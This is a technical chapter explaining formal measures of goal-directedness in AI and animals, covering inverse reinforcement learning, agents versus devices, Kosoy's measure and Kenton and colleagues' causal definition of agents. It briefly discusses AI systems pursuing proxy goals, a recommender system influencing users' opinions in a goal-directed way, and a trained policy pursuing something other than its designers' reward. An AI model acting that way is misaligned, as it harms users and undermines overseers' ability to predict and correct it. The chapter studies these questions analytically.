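Real behaviour is also rarely optimal for any interesting reward, as our mouse's wrong turns show. Brian Ziebart addressed both problems by choosing the most random policy that fits the evidence. Randomness is measured by *entropy*, which is −Σ p ln p for a choice with probabilities p. Entropy is 0 for a mouse that always makes the same choice, 0.69 for one that picks between two options with equal probability, and 0.50 for ours.

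The researcher first picks some features of behaviour, such as how often the mouse gets the cheese, and then considers every policy that matches the observed average. If the mouse succeeds 80% of the time overall, one matching policy always finds cheese on the left but finds it on the right only 60% of the time. But the average entropy of that policy's choices is only 0.34, and the data give no reason to suppose that the mouse treats the two sides differently. The matching policy with the highest entropy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

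Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, worked out what this policy looks like when there are many steps. It has the form

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. This is a *softmax policy*, and it is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. In Gleave and Toyer's notation,

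Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value V of the next state. The algorithm computes these values backwards from the last step. This is the standard calculation of an optimal policy, except that V is the logarithm of a sum instead of the largest Q. The reward r is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the softmax policy's average features match the observed ones.

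In the mouse's case there is only one step, so Q is just the reward. If cheese is worth Δ more than no cheese, the mouse goes towards it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). Setting this to 0.8 gives

Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A mouse that goes the right way 51% of the time has a gap of 0.04, and one that does so 99% of the time has a gap of 4.60. A mouse that gets the cheese 20% of the time has a gap of −1.39, which means it prefers to avoid cheese. For a mouse that always goes the right way, no finite gap is large enough. Zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it now predicts that the mouse goes each way half the time.

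Now suppose the mouse must make two turns. A correct first turn leads to a junction where one branch has cheese, worth 1.39, and the other has nothing. A wrong first turn leads to a junction with two empty branches. The first junction has value ln(4 + 1) = ln 5 and the second has value ln(1 + 1) = ln 2, so the mouse makes the correct first turn with probability 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. The mouse is less reliable here than at the final turn because it may still miss the cheese after a correct first turn.

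These figures fix the noise at one unit. More generally, the formula multiplies the rewards by a rationality parameter β, and the behaviour determines only the product of β and the gap, so the gap has the same weakness as Thurstone's ratio of utility to noise. MacDermott and colleagues use utilities of +1 and −1, which make the gap 2, and get β = ln 2 for the same mouse. With β fixed at 1, the formula predicts from those utilities that the mouse will succeed 88% of the time, and doubling them raises the prediction to 98%. Maximum entropy goal-directedness removes this dependence on scale by fitting β separately for each utility function.

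The word "causal" means that each action may depend only on what the system has observed so far. Gleave and Toyer show why this matters with an example of an agent that can take a long, safe path to its goal or a shortcut that may end badly. An earlier version of the method, designed for deterministic environments, weights whole sequences of events by their total reward. When outcomes depend on chance, it gives too much weight to sequences in which the shortcut happened to work, as if the agent could choose the outcome, and so predicts reckless behaviour.

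Ziebart and colleagues prove that their method's predictions have the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss of any based only on the average features and the known workings of the environment. They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. A rival method that looked for a reward making the demonstrations optimal performed poorly, because no such reward existed. Their method treated the errors as noise and recovered a reward whose optimal controller hovered at least as well as the demonstrator. Abel and colleagues call the maximum entropy approach standard, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses it to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

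### The goal and the way of pursuing it

The softmax formula assumes that mistakes are random and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. But people often make systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly underestimating how long a job will take. An observer who treats these mistakes as noise will misread them as preferences. The obvious remedy is to infer both the system's reward and how it chooses actions.

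Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They call the way of choosing a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward R and produces a policy p(R). An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proofs use deterministic policies, but the same point holds for the mouse, whose 80% success rate has at least four explanations:

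| How the mouse chooses | Reward for cheese minus reward for none |
|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | +1.39 |
| Softmax with β = 2, so it makes fewer mistakes for a given gap | +0.69 |
| Softmax with β = −1, so it tends to pick the worse option | −1.39 |
| Goes towards cheese 80% of the time whatever the reward | Any number, including 0 |

More observation does not help identify an agent's reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. A rational planner with reward R and an anti-rational planner with reward −R do the same thing in every state.

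Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum. One is a planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy. Another is a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward for doing whatever the policy does, which is the same construction that makes any behaviour maximise some utility function. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

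They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has a very short description. Neither point makes simplicity a much better guide, because a language that favoured the right answer would have the answer built into it, and in any ordinary language reversing two signs adds little complexity.

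The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the mouse's behaviour, because all four explanations lead to the same prediction, but it matters to someone who wants to help the mouse. They should provide cheese if the first explanation is right and take it away if the third is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about human rationality, an AI system that infers what people want and acts on it can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

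People do manage to judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. Dennett's intentional stance starts from the normative assumption that the system is rational. A formal measure that uses the softmax policy relies on a similar assumption, so the quality of its scores depends on how accurate that assumption is.

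### How much more evidence helps

Once an observer has assumed a planner, further evidence can narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, if a system follows a softmax policy, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant by watching it pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Potential shaping helps explain why, because the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) includes the discount factor γ. A bonus that does not affect behaviour at one discount factor therefore generally does at another.

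An observer who knows an AI system's reward exactly may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the system maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer doesn't know the rest of the system's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

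In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%. The AI then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observable in training. In one, treatment 1 will now help 80% of these patients and treatment 0 only 20%, while in the other, treatment 0 will help 80% and treatment 1 only 40%. An AI with the same goal and past behaviour could therefore choose either treatment, depending on which model it uses.

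They then calculate how far behaviour limits the possibilities. In the example, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. Because this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range, sometimes enough to rule one out. But if the AI learns only that the environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour never rules out any decision.

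The ranges widen if the AI pursues a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's own measure. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, and past behaviour provides no information.

Bellot and colleagues also define what it means for an AI to intend to be fair with respect to a characteristic such as sex. The AI meets this definition if, according to its own world model, changing that characteristic would not change the expected utility of its decisions for the person. They prove that every pattern of behaviour is compatible with an AI that meets this condition, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that an AI intends to be unfair in this sense. They also prove that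 an observer can't show from behaviour alone that an AI is close to being fair.

### The implicit reward of a language model

Language models provide a kind of evidence that mice don't, because a researcher with access to a model can calculate the exact probability it gives to any reply. Developers who train a model on a reward often add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. If π₀ is the earlier model and λ sets the size of the penalty, the best policy π gives reply y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

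π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Rearranging this gives the model's *implicit reward*,

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt. If the earlier model was equally likely to give either of two replies and the trained model chooses the first 80% of the time, the first reply's implicit reward is higher by λ ln 4. *Direct preference optimisation*, a training method introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and so fits the policy to raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

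The implicit reward is a useful record of what training changed, but it is weak evidence about goals. It equals the reward used in training only if training found the best possible policy. The formula also produces a reward for any two models that give every reply a nonzero probability. If a software fault garbled the model's weights, the formula would still produce a reward, and it would be high for garbled text.

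The same is true of inverse reinforcement learning in general. Researchers who use it assume that the system has a goal and work out which one fits best. Suppose a mouse runs left 80% of the time wherever the cheese is. If the reward may depend only on cheese, the best fit gives the same reward for finding the cheese as for missing it. If the reward may also depend on direction, the best fit gives 1.39 more for going left than for going right. The researcher gets an answer either way. Measures of goal-directedness add a comparison with a description that involves no goal, such as a coin flip. Compared with a coin flip, assuming a desire for cheese doesn't improve predictions of the mouse that runs left, but it does improve predictions of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

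## Agent or device: comparing two explanations of behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one with a goal and one without. They describe a *device* as following a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* as pursuing a goal with some rate of error. They then use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability of each explanation from the system's behaviour.

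The two descriptions are formal versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances, and three of Dennett's examples show how they compare. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while a desire to reach the ground would not explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as one running AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's policy network can play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead, so it is as mechanical as the thermostat. But a full mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

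### The two likelihoods

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule a device follows or which goal an agent has. Orseau and colleagues therefore use *mixtures*, which are weighted averages over many candidates. The device mixture M_d is the average probability that the candidate rules give to the observed actions. The agent mixture M_g is the same average over candidate goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

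P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For each goal, the model agent works out which actions are best. It takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, its error rate. Suppose the system takes a best action in h of T steps. For a known error rate, the probability of its actions is (1 − ε)ʰ εᵀ⁻ʰ, divided at each step by the number of actions the agent was choosing among. Call that number nₖ at step k. It is the number of best actions if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions if it did not. Since the observer doesn't know ε either, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1, which gives a closed formula:

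P(actions | goal) = 1/((T + 1) × C(T, h)) × Π 1/nₖ.

Here C(T, h) is the number of ways to pick h steps out of T. Only the list of best actions matters, not the utilities themselves, so rescaling a utility function changes nothing. The drawback is that all errors count the same, whether the mouse dawdles for a moment or runs into a trap. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) goes further and replaces utility with a single goal event, treating the agent as if it were trying to make that event as probable as possible.

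A device has a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, and the observer averages over their possible values too. If there are two possible actions, and the system takes one of them k of the n times a situation occurs, that situation contributes a factor of 1/((n + 1) × C(n, k)). The device's likelihood is the product of these factors.

### Scoring the mouse

Suppose we watch our mouse for ten runs. The cheese is on each side five times, and the mouse goes the right way four times out of five on both sides. For a goal of getting cheese, T is 10, h is 8 and every nₖ is 1, so the agent likelihood is 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495. A device has two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right. Each contributes 1/(6 × 5) = 1/30, so the device likelihood is 1/900. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then

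(1/495) / (1/495 + 1/900) ≈ 0.65.

Both explanations can fit the data equally well. An agent with an error rate of 0.2 gives these ten choices a probability of 1/149, and so does a device that goes the right way 80% of the time on each side. The difference comes from averaging over possible error rates, including those that fit the data less well. This lowers the probability of the choices by a factor of 3.3 for the agent, which has one unknown rate, and by a factor of 6.0 for the device, which has one for each situation. With 80 correct choices in 100 runs, 40 of 50 on each side, the probability of an agent rises to about 0.84.

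Other mice show what the comparison is sensitive to. Each of these also has ten runs, five with the cheese on each side:

| Behaviour | Agent likelihood | Device likelihood | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right way every time | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Right way 4 of 5 times on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Wrong way 4 of 5 times on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Right way 5 of 5 times on the left, 3 of 5 on the right | 1/495 | 1/360 | 0.42 |
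| Runs left 4 of 5 times wherever the cheese is | 1/2,772 | 1/900 | 0.25 |
| Always runs left | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

The method correctly handles the mice that run left, and it also works when a keeper gives the mouse cheese whichever way it goes. Both actions are then best at every step, so nₖ is always 2 and the agent likelihood of any ten choices is 1/11,264. If the mouse moves exactly as in the second row, its probability of being an agent falls to 0.07.

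The cheese-avoiding mouse gets the same score as the cheese-seeking one because the formula allows any error rate up to 1, so it counts the avoider as a cheese-seeker that is wrong 80% of the time. An observer could fix this by allowing only error rates below one half, or by adding "avoid cheese" to the list of goals and checking which goal fits with the lower error rate.

A mouse that flips a coin is a more serious problem. If it goes the right way in 50 of 100 runs, 25 on each side, its probability of being an agent is 0.80, barely below that of the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. The agent explanation fits random choices if the error rate is one half, and it has only one unknown rate, while the device explanation has two. In this small world the comparison mostly tests whether the mouse is equally accurate on both sides. One remedy is to add a third explanation, that the mouse picks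 each side with probability one half. If all three explanations start out equally likely, this one gets a probability of 0.87 for the coin-flipping mouse. For the mouse with 80 correct choices, the agent explanation is more than 20 million times as probable as the coin flip.

### Paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their definition in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a triangle through the grid along paths they chose and computed both likelihoods for each path. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon. The device could react only to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which could be empty, a wall or one of the balloons. With four possible moves in each of the 24 resulting situations, there were about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The device mixture also allowed these rules to make errors.

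The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
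| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 34.66 on the circling path, so assuming a goal predicted the path worse than random guessing. A rule for turning at walls predicts the wall-follower far better than the goal an observer might suppose it has, which is to avoid walls. The wall-follower's listed log-likelihoods differ by 25.46, while the posterior probability that Orseau and colleagues report implies a gap of 17.24. Either figure favours a device by more than ten million to one.

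The triangle on the slow route took 66 steps, when the shortest path took 36. It still comes out as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would get there. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to its balloon, because the longer path contains more evidence. The probability of being an agent therefore can't measure how strongly a system pursues its goal, since a clumsy system watched for a long time can score higher than an efficient one watched briefly.

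Orseau and colleagues used a different agent mixture for the path with a change of goal, in which the agent switches goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent's figure is 92.14 and the device is easily the better explanation. When no switches occur, allowing for them raises the agent's figure only slightly, by at most ln(t + 1) by step t. But an observer who allowed frequent switching could explain almost any path as a series of short-lived goals, so the definition depends on switches being rare.

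Random motion comes out as 92% device and 8% agent, but neither explanation fits well, since guessing each move with equal probability scores 138.63, better than both. The random triangle looks like a device, whereas the coin-flipping mouse looked like an agent, because some positions in the grid have tied best moves. To move at random, an agent needs an error rate of 0.75 where one of the four moves is best, but 0.5 where two are equally good. No single rate covers both cases, and the best compromise was about 0.6. The 92% therefore reflects the grid's layout more than it shows that random motion is mechanical.

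These six results match what most people would say about the paths, but they depend heavily on the choice of candidates. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner would have had no matching goal and might well have been classified as a device. The comparison was also uneven, since the agent explanation included a solved map of the whole grid and the device had access to only one cell. A machine that replayed a memorised route to the blue balloon would probably be classified as an agent, because no rule in the device mixture could store the route.

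### Counting the length of the description

The verdict from a fixed list of rules and goals depends on what its writer chose to include. Orseau and colleagues therefore also describe an idealised version that includes every rule and goal a computer program can express. A rule whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s. If some program of ℓ bits predicts the system correctly, the mixture's total loss is at most ℓ bits above that program's loss, however long the record gets.

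With these weights, comparing likelihoods amounts to comparing description lengths, because the negative base-2 logarithm of a likelihood is the number of bits needed to write down the behaviour using that explanation. This guards against trivial goals. A utility function that rewards a system for following exactly the rule it already follows takes about as long to write down as the rule, so describing the system as an agent doesn't shorten the description.

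The guard is weaker than it looks, because the device mixture contains every program, including one that takes a goal and calculates how to achieve it. Orseau and colleagues point out that any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, with a fixed penalty for including this "interpreter". The agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that penalty, however purposeful the system is. For deterministic devices, the trivial goal similarly limits the device explanation's advantage, apart from a term that grows slowly with the length of the record. If only program length counts, the choice between the two explanations can depend on a few bits that vary with the programming language.

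Orseau and colleagues propose fixing this with the *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for running time. A device that contains a planner is then penalised for the time it spends planning. The agent explanation avoids this penalty because the definition of an agent already includes finding the best action. Orseau and colleagues recognise that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). They don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

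### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has proposed a measure that gives a degree of agency instead of a choice between two categories. An early form is in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an essay by Kosoy and Appel on an alignment research forum. It scores a program, for a given goal, by

−log Pr(a random policy does at least as well).

Suppose the random policies are coin flips. The probability of guessing right in at least eight of ten runs is then 56/1,024, so our mouse scores 4.2 bits. With 80 right out of 100, it would score about 31 bits. Unlike a count of successes, this score is higher for results that are harder to get by luck.

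Coin flips are a poor baseline, though, because a mouse that ran left 100 times would score 100 bits for the goal "run left". Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, under which policies with short programs are common. "Always run left" is a very short program, so many random policies match it and the mouse scores almost nothing.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, no longer assumes that the observer knows the goal, and charges for its complexity. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. One version of the measure for a policy π is

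g′(π) = max over U and M of [ −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well) − K(U, M) ],

where U is a utility function and M is a programming language that fixes the system's initial beliefs, since hypotheses that are short in M count as more likely. (Strictly, the maximum is a limit that no single goal may reach.) Kosoy slightly prefers a second version, which replaces chance with difficulty:

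g(π) = max over U and M of [ K(simplest policy that does at least as well) − K(U, M) ].

A high score requires a goal that is short to state but that no short program achieves as well as π does. The trivial goal of following π does not meet this requirement. Only π itself is sure to satisfy it, so the first term is at most K(π), and stating the goal also takes about K(π) bits, so the score is roughly zero. The first term has the same limit for every goal, so g can never be much more than K(π). Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference language shifts the score by at most a constant. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and maximises expected utility, and it has an infinite score.

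Kosoy argues that such a measure makes it possible to infer goals from behaviour, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann. The measure rules out their trivial goals. It also rules out their anti-rational planner, but by definition, because a policy gets its score only by doing well at U. Kosoy therefore assumes rationality rather than deriving it. It is unsettled whether the goal is then unique. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must agree locally up to rescaling, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold.

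Another problem is that K ignores running time. A short program that searches all possible games of Go would eventually play perfectly, so by this standard AlphaGo's skill is easy to match and AlphaGo could score low. Kosoy expects to replace K with a measure that accounts for computing resources, as Orseau and colleagues did with the speed prior.

### Small behaviours, priors and a lucky rock

Description length works poorly for systems as simple as the mouse. Ten left-or-right choices take 10 bits to write down without any theory. The agent explanation with a known goal reduces this to 8.95 bits, and the device explanation reduces it to 9.81. In almost any programming language, defining cheese would take more than the roughly one bit that the agent explanation saves. Under Kosoy's measure, the mouse does no better after a million runs, because "go towards the cheese" is a short program.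 Both idealised definitions are meant for complex behaviour with a simple purpose, so someone who thinks that mice or thermostats have goals will find them too strict.

The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Starting from even odds, the probability that our mouse is an agent was 0.65 after ten runs. Starting from 1%, it would be about 2%. If we keep the even odds but make cheese one of four equally likely goals, and the other three explain none of the behaviour, the probability falls from 0.65 to 0.31. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and call the probability subjective because it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. That is reasonable for a definition modelled on Dennett's stance, but awkward for a regulator or a court, because two experts could apply the definition correctly to the same records and still disagree about whether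 a system is an agent.

Choosing the goals after seeing the behaviour further inflates the probability of agency. Imagine a rock that rolls into a gap in a dyke and keeps a field dry for 100 days, 50 stormy and 50 calm. The rock could stay or roll away, and staying is always the best way to keep the field dry, so the agent likelihood is 1/101. A device with separate probabilities for stormy and calm days has a likelihood of 1/51², or 1/2,601. The comparison therefore gives a probability of 0.96 that the rock is an agent. Giving half the device weight to rules that ignore the weather lowers this only to 0.66. If the observer had instead listed 100 equally likely goals in advance, and only keeping the field dry explained the behaviour, the original probability would have been 0.20 instead of 0.96.

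Kosoy's measure excludes the rock because "stay put" is about the shortest possible policy, but it also excludes the cheese-seeking mouse because the mouse's policy is short too. An observer could tell the two apart by moving the gap and the cheese and seeing whether the rock or the mouse follows.

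## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

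"Discovering Agents" claims two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Its definition works even for a single choice between left and right, and it does not count a rock as an agent just because the rock reaches a good outcome by luck. However, an observer can't apply the definition just by watching the system. They must change the effects of its actions, or know the system well enough to predict how it would respond if those effects changed.

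### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese, which it can't see, is on the right with probability 0.9. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, so the expected utilities are

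right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

The mouse should go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the chances of getting the cheese by going left and by going right swap, and a mouse that adapts will go left. The chances also swap if the experimenter leaves the cheese's placement alone but changes the ice so that it carries the mouse the wrong way three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again.

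The causal diagram has three variables in a row: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U. To represent changes in how the world works, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is the 0.75, the mechanism of U is the 0.9, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

Researchers who use causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. Moving a weather station up a mountain changes the temperature it records, but not the law that relates temperature to altitude. Agents are an exception. For example, when a mouse looks for cheese on an icy surface, its decision rule depends on where the cheese usually is and how slippery the ice is. The definition uses this kind of dependence to identify agents.

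Changing a mechanism is different from changing an ordinary variable. Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter changes a variable by moving the cheese in a single round, the mouse can't know this and so can't adapt. If the experimenter changes the mechanism by moving the cheese in every round, the mouse can learn about the change, and the experimenter can record its new rule once its behaviour has settled.

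### What a decision is for

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only because it affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two tests to separate what an agent values from what is merely useful to it. Take any variable V that might be a decision and any variable W that might be its purpose. V is a decision made for the sake of W if

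1. V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else, and
2. V's mechanism stops responding to those changes when V no longer affects anything.

The cheese passes the first test because utility has no further effects in the diagram to cut off, and the mouse's rule responds to where the cheese is. It passes the second because, if the experimenter then carries the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location. Position fails the first test because, if the mouse is equally likely to get cheese on every square, it has no reason to adapt to the ice.

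The second test excludes changes that have nothing to do with consequences. In a damper climate, a wooden door sticks more when pushed, but it would do so even if nothing depended on whether it opened.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the variables and a mechanism for each, and specify how to measure and change all of them.
2. Take every ordered pair of items from this list. Hold everything else fixed, vary the first item, and draw an arrow if the second responds.
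3. Apply the two tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the arrows that pass as *terminal*.
4. Where a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, label V a decision and W a utility.
5. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent. Everything left over is a chance event.

This takes many experiments. The mouse-on-ice example has three variables and three mechanisms, which make 30 ordered pairs. Ten variables and their mechanisms make 380 pairs, and for each pair the experimenter may have to try every combination of settings for the other 18 items. If each item has only two settings, there are 262,144 combinations per pair. Faster methods exist, but they usually need extra assumptions.

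Researchers can also apply the procedure as a thought experiment to check diagrams they have drawn by intuition. In one proposal, designers would train a recommender system on clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions instead of on actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the designers fit the model to past data about users, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the system would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

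### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every decision, utility and chance event correctly, and assigns each decision and utility to the right agent, under five assumptions:

- Causal paths from decisions to utilities link each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and separate agents have separate groups.
- Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
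- An agent whose best options are tied always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them.
- The experimenter can make any variable respond to its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof uses the last assumption to set up a bet. The experimenter arranges for the agent's utility to be 1 if it chooses option 1 and 0 if it chooses option 0. A maximiser chooses option 1, then switches to option 0 when the experimenter reverses the payoffs. If the experimenter cuts the choice off from all its effects, every rule is equally good, so the fixed way of breaking ties guarantees that the agent no longer responds to the payoffs.

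The first assumption rules out some ordinary cases. If a robot assistant and its user both want the user's preferences satisfied, the procedure merges them into one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats such merging as a separate question, because several simple AI agents might together form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. The procedure also misses an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy.

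Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption more problematic than the rest, but the second, that agents already maximise expected utility, is at least as demanding for real AI systems. The theorem shows that if a world contains only perfect maximisers and passive mechanisms, the right experiments can distinguish them and identify what each maximiser is maximising. Because the theorem assumes that agents are maximisers, it is not evidence that the systems the procedure identifies as agents maximise expected utility.

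A mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80% of the time is not a perfect maximiser, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but an experimenter can still run the test. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse gets the cheese only by running away from it. If the mouse learns to run away 80% of the time, its rule has adapted, and its choice counts as a decision made for the sake of cheese. Mice that flip a coin or always run left do not adapt. A mouse that avoids cheese does adapt, and it gets the same diagram as the cheese-seeker because the diagram shows which variable an agent cares about but not which values it prefers.

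### Thermostats and frozen policies

The definition requires an agent's rule for choosing actions to change when the effects of those actions change. Moving the cheese where the 80% mouse can see it would not have been a good test of this. A mouse with the fixed rule "run towards the cheese" follows the cheese to either side without changing its rule, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature.

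An ordinary thermostat fails this test, as Levine's air conditioner example showed. But if the designers had known that the thermostat would control an air conditioner, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Similarly, a plumber who picks a rock to fit a pipe would pick a larger one for a wider pipe.

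The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen after training, it usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. So the training process is an agent, while the trained policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

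Including the training process in the analysis can identify the wrong goal for predicting what a deployed system will do. If the designers of the CoinRun agent had changed what they rewarded and retrained it, they would have got a different policy. The procedure would therefore identify the designers' reward as the goal of the whole system, even though the frozen policy pursues something else.

### Adapting to a prompt

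Language models are harder to classify because they can change their behaviour a great deal without any change to their weights. Suppose a model manages a server, and its instructions state that the "start" and "stop" commands have swapped meanings. If the model then uses each command where it would have used the other, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without retraining.

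*Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, applies Dennett's four levels of agent to language models. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. The essay classes language models as probably Gregorian, the highest level, because people can teach them things in a prompt.

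Whether this satisfies the formal definition depends on what counts as the model's decision rule. If the rule is the whole function from prompts to replies, the notice about the commands is just another input and leaves the rule unchanged. If the rule is how the model acts for the rest of the task once it has read its instructions, the notice changes the rule. Abel and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for policies in general. We can call a policy adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because the same input always gets the same output. For a long task, treating the rule as how the model acts after reading its instructions fits the definition better, since the model learns about the change before it starts to act.

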